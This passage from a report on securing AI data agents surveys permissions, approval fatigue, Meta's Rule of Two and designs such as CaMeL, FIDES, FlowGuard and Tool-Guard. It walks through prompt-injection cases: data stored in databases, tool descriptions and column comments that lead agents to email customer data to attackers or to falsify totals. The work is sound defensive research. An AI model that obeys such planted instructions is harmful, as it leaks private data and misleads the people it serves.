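Many agents connect through a shared service account, so a question from a junior employee runs with the same rights as one from the finance director. According to *Security and guardrails* from the database vendor Exasol, the remote version of its MCP server has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can use the database with the credentials stored on the server. Exasol therefore recommends restricting network access and giving the server an account with as few rights as possible.

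Alternatively, each user can sign in, so that the agent has only that user's rights. commercetools (2026), which sells software for online shops, offers both options. By default, agents share one credential and can use every tool the company has set up. If the company chooses individual sign-in, the agent gets only the tools that the user's permissions allow. Snowflake's *External OAuth and configurable scopes for MCP servers (General availability)* (2026) describes a similar option for its databases, with sign-in through the company's usual login system. Supabase (2026) added a similar option for employees who connect through Claude.

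Individual sign-in also makes row-level security effective. In the attack on a Supabase support desk, the agent used an account exempt from it. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) presents a design in which each tool call carries the signed-in user's identity, so the database applies the row-level rules for that user. The example tool returns only the titles of up to 20 unfinished tasks and accepts no SQL, so an injection can do little through it.

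But planted text can wait until someone with wide access, such as the finance director, asks the question that retrieves it.

Permissions can also allow more than their names suggest. Until August 2026, a Supabase access token gave full access to its owner's account, across all projects. Supabase (2026) acknowledged this when it introduced tokens with narrower rights. The new tokens did not yet work with its MCP server, so anyone connecting an agent through that server still needed a full-access token. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), published on a small trade site, reports that the server began enforcing the narrower rights in October.

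Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) explains that, for a few more weeks, a token limited to development copies could still merge a copy into the live database and so change production. Supabase blocked these merges on 12 November. Users can still create full-access tokens, which the new check doesn't cover.

### Blocking the ways out

OpenAI advises companies to prevent data theft by blocking destinations they haven't approved, and to place this check as close as possible to where the data would leave.

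Lists of approved domains did not stop the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests a stricter rule for a travel assistant, which may open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never one it has built itself. This should stop both attacks, since each required the agent to write the stolen data into the address.

A company also needs to check its tools in combination, and repeat the check whenever one of them changes. An update may let a previously read-only connector write data, so OpenAI recommends keeping new functions off until someone has reviewed them.

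### Human approval

Many programs that run agents ask the user to approve each tool call. In principle this can stop any harmful action, but users are unlikely to review so many requests carefully. An example in LangChain's tutorial takes four tool calls to answer one simple question. An employee who asks 20 such questions a day would have to approve about 80 calls, nearly all of them harmless. Supabase recommends approval but says user fatigue "will happen", and warns that an attacker may push the suspicious part of a request off the screen.

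User approval is a particularly weak safeguard for data agents, because companies install them partly for staff who can't read SQL. In the support-desk attack, the harmful queries went through the same SQL tool as ordinary ones, so a user would have had to read the SQL to notice anything wrong.

OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer an action's effect, the data affected and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is too little information. A request such as "Send 4,000 customer addresses to this outside account" is much easier to judge than a query. Asking only about actions with serious consequences would also keep requests few enough for people to read. OpenAI points out that if the reviewer refuses to let the agent send a message, the agent has still read the sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route.

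### Supabase's advice on production data

In September 2025, after the published attack, Supabase advised customers never to connect agents directly to production data, the live records of a business, and to use development databases or data with the private details disguised instead. Its documentation from May 2026 repeats this advice but adds that anyone who must use real data should choose read-only mode. In this mode, the server runs every query through a read-only account and, according to Supabase's technical notes, switches off the tools that change a project. Supabase recommends the mode as a default, but users who type in the server's basic address have to turn it on themselves.

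By October 2026, Supabase was encouraging customers to let agents check production. In *Operate with confidence*, Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) describe ready-made prompts for having an agent look for errors, slow queries and security problems every hour or every day. They tell customers to use read-only mode and limit the agent to one project. A scheduled run can't stop to ask for approval, so the customer approves the necessary read-only tools in advance.

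This is a reasonable trade-off, because read-only access is more dependable than a tired reviewer. But logs can contain text that outsiders wrote, such as the web addresses they tried to open. The prompts tell the agent to ignore instructions in logs and query results, but Supabase had found a year earlier that such warnings were not enough. Customers can also have the agent file its reports in another service, which gives it a way to send data.

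Supabase expects people to supervise agents less in future. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that agents now create about 60 per cent of the databases on Supabase, and that the company is redesigning its product for agents that work without human intervention.

The shop's employees want to know what actually sold, so development data is of little use to them. TigerData suggests giving the agent a copy of the production database. A copy protects the original from changes, but it contains the same private data and planted text. Replacing each email address in the copy with a code would protect the addresses and still let the agent count repeat customers, but it wouldn't remove a phone number that a customer had typed into a complaint.

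### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta combined several of these limits into one rule in October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as human approval. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes the rule as a generalisation of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The main addition is that C includes making changes, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes records.

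The shop could build three agents that comply.

| Properties | What the agent does | What a supplier's planted text could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reads descriptions and orders, but can't send or change anything | A false answer to an employee |
| A and C | Reads descriptions and emails suppliers, without access to customer data | Misleading emails to other suppliers |
| B and C | Reads orders and emails customers, but never receives text from outsiders | Nothing, if the shop has labelled its columns correctly |

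Meta writes that an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent with only A and C. This is true of its own example, a test environment, but misleading emails could do the shop real harm. One could argue that the shop's email account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Whether an agent satisfies the rule then depends on what a company calls sensitive.

Applying the rule only within a single session leaves another gap. An agent with A and C could read a supplier's catalogue and save a false note. In a later session, an agent with B and C could load that note as if it were the company's own. Each session would comply, but together they would have all three properties. To prevent this, the shop would have to record that the note came from outside text.

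Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but objects that it restricts what agents can do and that human approval shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails". Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, that approval doesn't suit agents working in the background, and that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

### The cost to an analyst

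An analyst's agent is valuable because it can read many kinds of data. For example, to find out whether customers who complain about a trowel buy from the shop again, it needs both the complaints, which outsiders wrote, and the order history, which is private.

The agent can do this work without sending or changing anything, so the shop loses least by choosing A and B. An employee who wants to share the report can copy it into an email. If the analysis also needs information from the web, such as competitors' prices, Meta's rule allows the agent to collect it first, as long as the agent permanently loses its outside connection before it gets access to private data.

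Limits on what an agent can read can make its answers wrong. Row-level security and query rewriting leave out forbidden rows without an error message. If a regional manager who may see only northern orders asks for the shop's total revenue, the database returns the northern total, and the agent may present it as the whole shop's. The agent's answer should therefore state which rows the user is allowed to see.

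OpenAI warns that limits which make legitimate work difficult can also push staff towards less governed tools. If an employee exports the orders table and uploads it to a personal chatbot account, none of the shop's restrictions apply to that copy. OpenAI suggests starting with a narrow, clearly defined purpose and widening the agent's access as the company gains evidence that its limits work.

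## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but planted text can still influence which permitted actions the agent takes. To prevent this, a developer can have the agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text, or track that text so that it can't affect the choice.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

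| Design | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | The content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | How the agent treats that one document |
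| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer, if the results contain planted text |

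Map-reduce would suit the task of finding the most common kinds of complaint in a set of 200. A separate model call reads each complaint and assigns it to one of a few categories, and ordinary code counts the complaints in each category. A planted complaint can then change only its own category.

### An SQL agent that never reads the rows

One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an agent that answers questions by writing SQL queries and Python code. In the naive design, the model has complete access to the database and can run any code. It reads each result to decide whether to revise its queries or return an answer, so it is exposed to any instructions planted in the data.

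In a safer version, the model still writes the query and the code, but only the code processes the result. If an employee asks the shop's agent which garden tools sold best and what they are for, the code prints the names, descriptions and sales totals of the top five. A planted instruction may appear on the employee's screen, but no model reads it. The employee has to read the suppliers' descriptions, because no model summarises them.

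The agent also can no longer judge whether a result answers the question. If it searches for a country under a name that the database doesn't use, the query returns nothing and the agent doesn't detect the failure. The code could report the number of rows to the model, which would be fairly safe. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to influence the model through such a check, for example if an error message quotes a stored value.

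They also note that someone who types questions to the agent can still inject instructions directly. Running the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the code needs, protects the live systems. But private data can still leak through the analysis and charts the code produces, and the code can explore the sandbox.

### CaMeL on the shop's data

Willison (2023) introduced the separation of planning from reading in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planning model refers to untrusted text only by a placeholder, such as "summary 1", and never sees the text itself. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea and corrects a weakness in it.

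Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to email last quarter's sales report to the accountant, whose address is in a shared file. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the request into a program, roughly like this:

```
report  = run_query("SELECT name, SUM(revenue) ...")
file    = open_file("contacts")
address = reading_model("Find the accountant's address", file)
send_email(recipient=address, body=report)
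```

The planning model writes all four lines before the file is opened, so an instruction in the file to delete the orders table has no effect on the program. The reading model has no tools to carry it out.

But the reading model may still follow an instruction to return the attacker's address, and the last line would then send the report there. The 2023 design doesn't prevent this. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter and labels every value. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others, so it can trace the address to a file that most of the staff can edit. Before sending the email, it applies the shop's rule that recipients must come from a trusted source, and asks the employee to approve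 the address.

The design can also improve privacy. The planning model receives the employee's request but not the sales figures, so the shop could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller one on its own computers to read the figures.

DeepMind's researchers write that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and approval requests still work only if the user pays attention to them.

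### Gaps in CaMeL's labels

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program changes a value only if a secret, such as a customer's balance, meets some condition. If the program makes the change, CaMeL labels the new value secret. If it doesn't, the value keeps its public label, even though the lack of a change reveals something about the balance. The program can then leak that information by sending an email only if the value is unchanged.

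CaMeL also retries after a rule blocks a program. Whether the rule blocks the program can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An outsider would probably find either weakness hard to exploit through a stored record, because the planning model writes the program without reading the record.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every step passes on the labels. They gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can't escape through a program's values, although the program may still reveal something by failing to finish. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned off. Turning on the rules halved CaMeL's completion rate. Attacks on the new agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

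*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a program's whole run. CaMeL's checks apply to individual tool calls, so they can't easily express a requirement that something eventually happen, such as the agent deleting every temporary copy it makes of the customer table.

### Injections that pass between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system with a coordinating agent that could call a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL without any rules on values. They asked the system to send a colleague named Julie a summary of the job applicants over Slack, and planted in the database an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

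The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent sent the messaging agent the summary, including the planted instruction. The messaging agent's planning model treated this message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this split, the text planted in the trial would have been among the values and so would not have reached the messaging agent's planning model.

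Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacked cases for each model and design.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

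The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, so the result for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL doesn't show that the model is immune. CaMeL's results depend less on the choice of attacks, because the attacker's text never reaches the planning model, however it is worded.

On 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at writing programs for data they can't see. But the tests used no rules on values, and Garby and colleagues found that such rules can lower the completion rate considerably.

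The original system's effect on task completion is less certain. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report second-hand that it completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks.

### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which the model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. FIDES hides any tool result that is less trusted than the text already in the model's context. In the shop, the planning model could see the revenue totals but only placeholders for the suppliers' descriptions. It could pass a placeholder to another tool or have a separate reading model process the hidden text.

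FIDES combines labels whenever it combines data. If sales and finance may read one record, and finance and purchasing may read another, only finance may read a report based on both. The list of people who could have influenced the report includes everyone who could have written to either record.

Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. An important action may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and data may go only to people its label allows to read it. A developer can also restrict the reading model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether any complaint mentions rust. A planted complaint might change the answer, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction to the planning model.

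Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without these restricted answers, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that puts every result straight into the context. The table shows the completion rate without attacks, averaged over the four types of task, and the researchers' own count of successful attacks.

| Agent | Rules | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
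| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 0 |

The rules stopped all the attacks, with or without FIDES. Under those rules, hiding text raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by eight percentage points, a gain Costa and colleagues emphasise. But FIDES with its rules still completed about 34 points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger model, the gain over the basic agent under the same rules rose to 16 points.

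Some tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks this if the file is untrusted. The shop's agent would have the same problem with its shared file of business definitions.

The labels must also match who can write the data. Costa and colleagues give a company database search as an example of a tool that returns trusted information. In the shop, a trusted label would let a supplier's instruction reach the planning model.

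### FlowGuard's rule for query results

A database can also withhold untrusted text before it reaches the agent. FlowGuard, which Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a paper for the January 2026 database conference CIDR, checks the stored data behind each row of a query result. It returns the row only if none of that data is unsanitised. For a query *Q* on a database *D*, the rule is:

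∀*o* ∈ *Q*(*D*), ∀*v* ∈ *D*: (*v* ⇝ *o*) ⇒ ¬Unsanitised(*v*)

Here *o* is a row of the result, *v* is a stored value, and *v* ⇝ *o* means that *v* contributed to *o*. In the proposed version, every table has a column that marks each row as sanitised or unsanitised. Anything a user or agent writes starts as unsanitised, and the mark changes once the row passes a check, such as human review or a search for suspicious patterns. FlowGuard rewrites each query so that the database applies the rule while running the query.

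Suppose an employee asks for revenue by product, which requires a join of the products and orders tables. The folding trowel's row, *p*, matches two orders, *a* and *b*. Database researchers write the origin of the trowel's total as

*p* × *a* + *p* × *b*

where × stands for a join and + for combining the joined rows. If *p* and *a* are sanitised but *b* has an unchecked delivery note, FlowGuard withholds the trowel's entire row. It does so even though the query never asked for the note, because the mark covers the whole order.

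This could badly distort a sales ranking. If a random 1 per cent of orders are unchecked, a sanitised product with ten orders has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of appearing in the result. A product with 300 orders has only a 5 per cent chance, so best-sellers are the most likely to disappear. FlowGuard can instead stop the whole query with an error, which is less misleading but leaves the employee without an answer. Marking each free-text column separately would avoid the problem here, since the revenue figures come from the checkout system.

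FlowGuard can ensure that the query returns only checked data, but the protection is no better than the check. A pattern search that misses an injection will mark it as sanitised. Summers and colleagues also leave open how to follow text through a series of queries.

The early FlowGuard experiment measured speed and did not test resistance to injection. It used a different rule, which withheld any result row based on fewer than 1,500 records from one table. FlowGuard added almost no time to standard benchmark queries in most cases.

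### The planner must read the schema

These designs keep stored values away from the planning model, but they can't hide the schema, because the model needs table and column names to write a query. CaMeL's planning model writes code to process a result before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of every result to the tool descriptions. For a database, that format includes the column names.

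The guarantees assume that this information is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues class "tool or environment descriptions" as trusted and allow the plan to depend on them. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted. If an agent fetches the schema with a tool, as in LangChain's tutorial, a strict system would treat the result as untrusted and hide it from the planning model, which then couldn't write the query. The developer therefore has to declare the schema trusted, and the planning model then receives a planted column comment as trusted text.

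Suppose the comment tells the model to email customers' addresses to an outsider. The model may include this step in its plan, and a check on the recipient's source might pass because the recipient's address seems to come from the plan itself. A rule about who may receive customer data would still block the email. That rule wouldn't help against a comment that says revenue must be multiplied by 1.5, because the resulting query doesn't send anything to anyone.

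A company could protect the schema in several ways, which have very different levels of support.

| Protection | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, frozen description | An engineer approves a fixed copy of the schema, and the planning model reads only that copy | Proposal |
| Neutral aliases | A program replaces names such as customer_email with c17 and restores them before running the query | Proposal |
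| Alerts on changes | A program compares comments with approved versions and holds back any that differ | Proposal |
| Isolated planning | The model plans with different groups of tool descriptions hidden from each other | Tested on tool descriptions, not on database schemas |

A frozen description keeps later changes to the database from reaching the planning model. But the agent can't use a new column until someone approves it, and its queries will fail if an engineer renames an old one. Whoever reviews the description also has to catch anything already planted in it, including false rules that only another department would recognise as false.

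Aliases remove any instruction in a name, such as a column heading from a supplier's spreadsheet. They also remove the name's meaning, so the model can't tell from "c17" which column holds revenue. The company would have to supply a trusted description of each alias, so it would still have to review the schema. Alternatively, a reading model could assign each column to one of a few fixed types, such as money, date or email address. This borrows the idea of restricted answers from FIDES. A planted name could then only cause a wrong classification, but the planning model might not be able to tell revenue before refunds from revenue after them.

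Alerts require less work because an engineer checks only the comments that have changed, but they don't reveal instructions that were already there when the company approved the first version. They would also be a nuisance with machine-written descriptions, whose wording may change each time a model generates them.

### Isolated planning for tool descriptions

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called Tool-Guard against poisoned tool descriptions. In the attack, one tool's description contains an instruction to use another tool first, for example to send money to the attacker, so the poisoned tool itself never has to run.

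Tool-Guard starts with all the tools in one group. Each time the planning model proposes a tool call, a checking model that isn't given the tool descriptions judges whether the call fits the user's task and whether details such as the recipient come from the user's request or an earlier result. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the requested tool into a second group. The planning model then plans separately for each group, using only that group's descriptions. In the example, the payment tool remains available, but the poisoned description can no longer influence how the model uses it.

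The researchers poisoned about 40 per cent of AgentDojo's tools. The table gives the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini. PAIR and TAP are automated methods that repeatedly revise the poisoned text to get past the checks.

| Attack | Without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned descriptions | 10.31% | 0.00% |
| Revised by PAIR | 15.45% | 2.06% |
| Revised by TAP | 13.40% | 0.00% |

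AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so 2.06 per cent probably represents two successes. Tool-Guard increased the agent's token use by about 45 per cent when there were no attacks, and tasks took about 3.7 times as long.

The checks seem to provide most of the security. When the researchers removed the grouping and kept the checks, the attack success rate in their GPT-4o test stayed at 2.06 per cent, but the agent completed only 55.67 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 72.16 per cent for the full system. The grouping thus mainly helps the agent carry on after a check rejects a call. Since a model performs the checks, Tool-Guard doesn't offer the same kind of guarantee as CaMeL's separation of planning from stored text.

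The method would be hard to apply to database schemas. An agent can often consider tools separately, but it can't write a join of products and orders without seeing both tables' columns. A planted comment may also change a query that the agent needs to run anyway. The checking model would then receive a sales query for a sales question, with nothing obviously out of place.

### False facts in a correctly planned calculation

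Separating planning from reading stops some false facts from affecting the result. Suppose a supplier writes in a product description that all revenue must be multiplied by 1.5. If the planning model has already written the query for the sales totals, the model that reads the description can't change it.

| Where the false statement is | Effect on the sales total |
|---|---|
| Product description that only the reading model sees | None, if the query is already fixed |
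| Column comment | The planning model may put the multiplier in the query |
| Shared file that the planning model trusts | The same |
| Shared file that only the reading model sees | The multiplier changes the total if the plan asks the reading model for one |
| Stored revenue figure | The total is wrong even though the query is correct |

A false description can still affect the rest of the answer. When the reading model explains what a trowel is for, a supplier may be able to make it recommend the trowel or say nothing. Costa and colleagues describe a similar email that makes the reading model produce an empty summary. Planted text can also influence a choice that the plan leaves open. If the program leaves out products with safety complaints, a false complaint can remove a rival's trowel from the ranking without adding any step to the plan.

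Benchmark results can hide such effects. By AgentDojo's criteria, 20 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and three against FIDES with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues excluded all of them from their count. One of their reasons was that some attacks changed only text, without altering the agent's actions or revealing secrets. Excluding those attacks is reasonable in a test of harmful actions, but a company that relies on its agent for sales reports would care about altered text.

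FIDES normally doesn't check replies to the user because it treats them as harmless. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can apply the rules to replies as well. The shop's agent could then warn the employee that a total depends on a file most of the staff can edit. The employee would know which file to check, though not whether the total was wrong.
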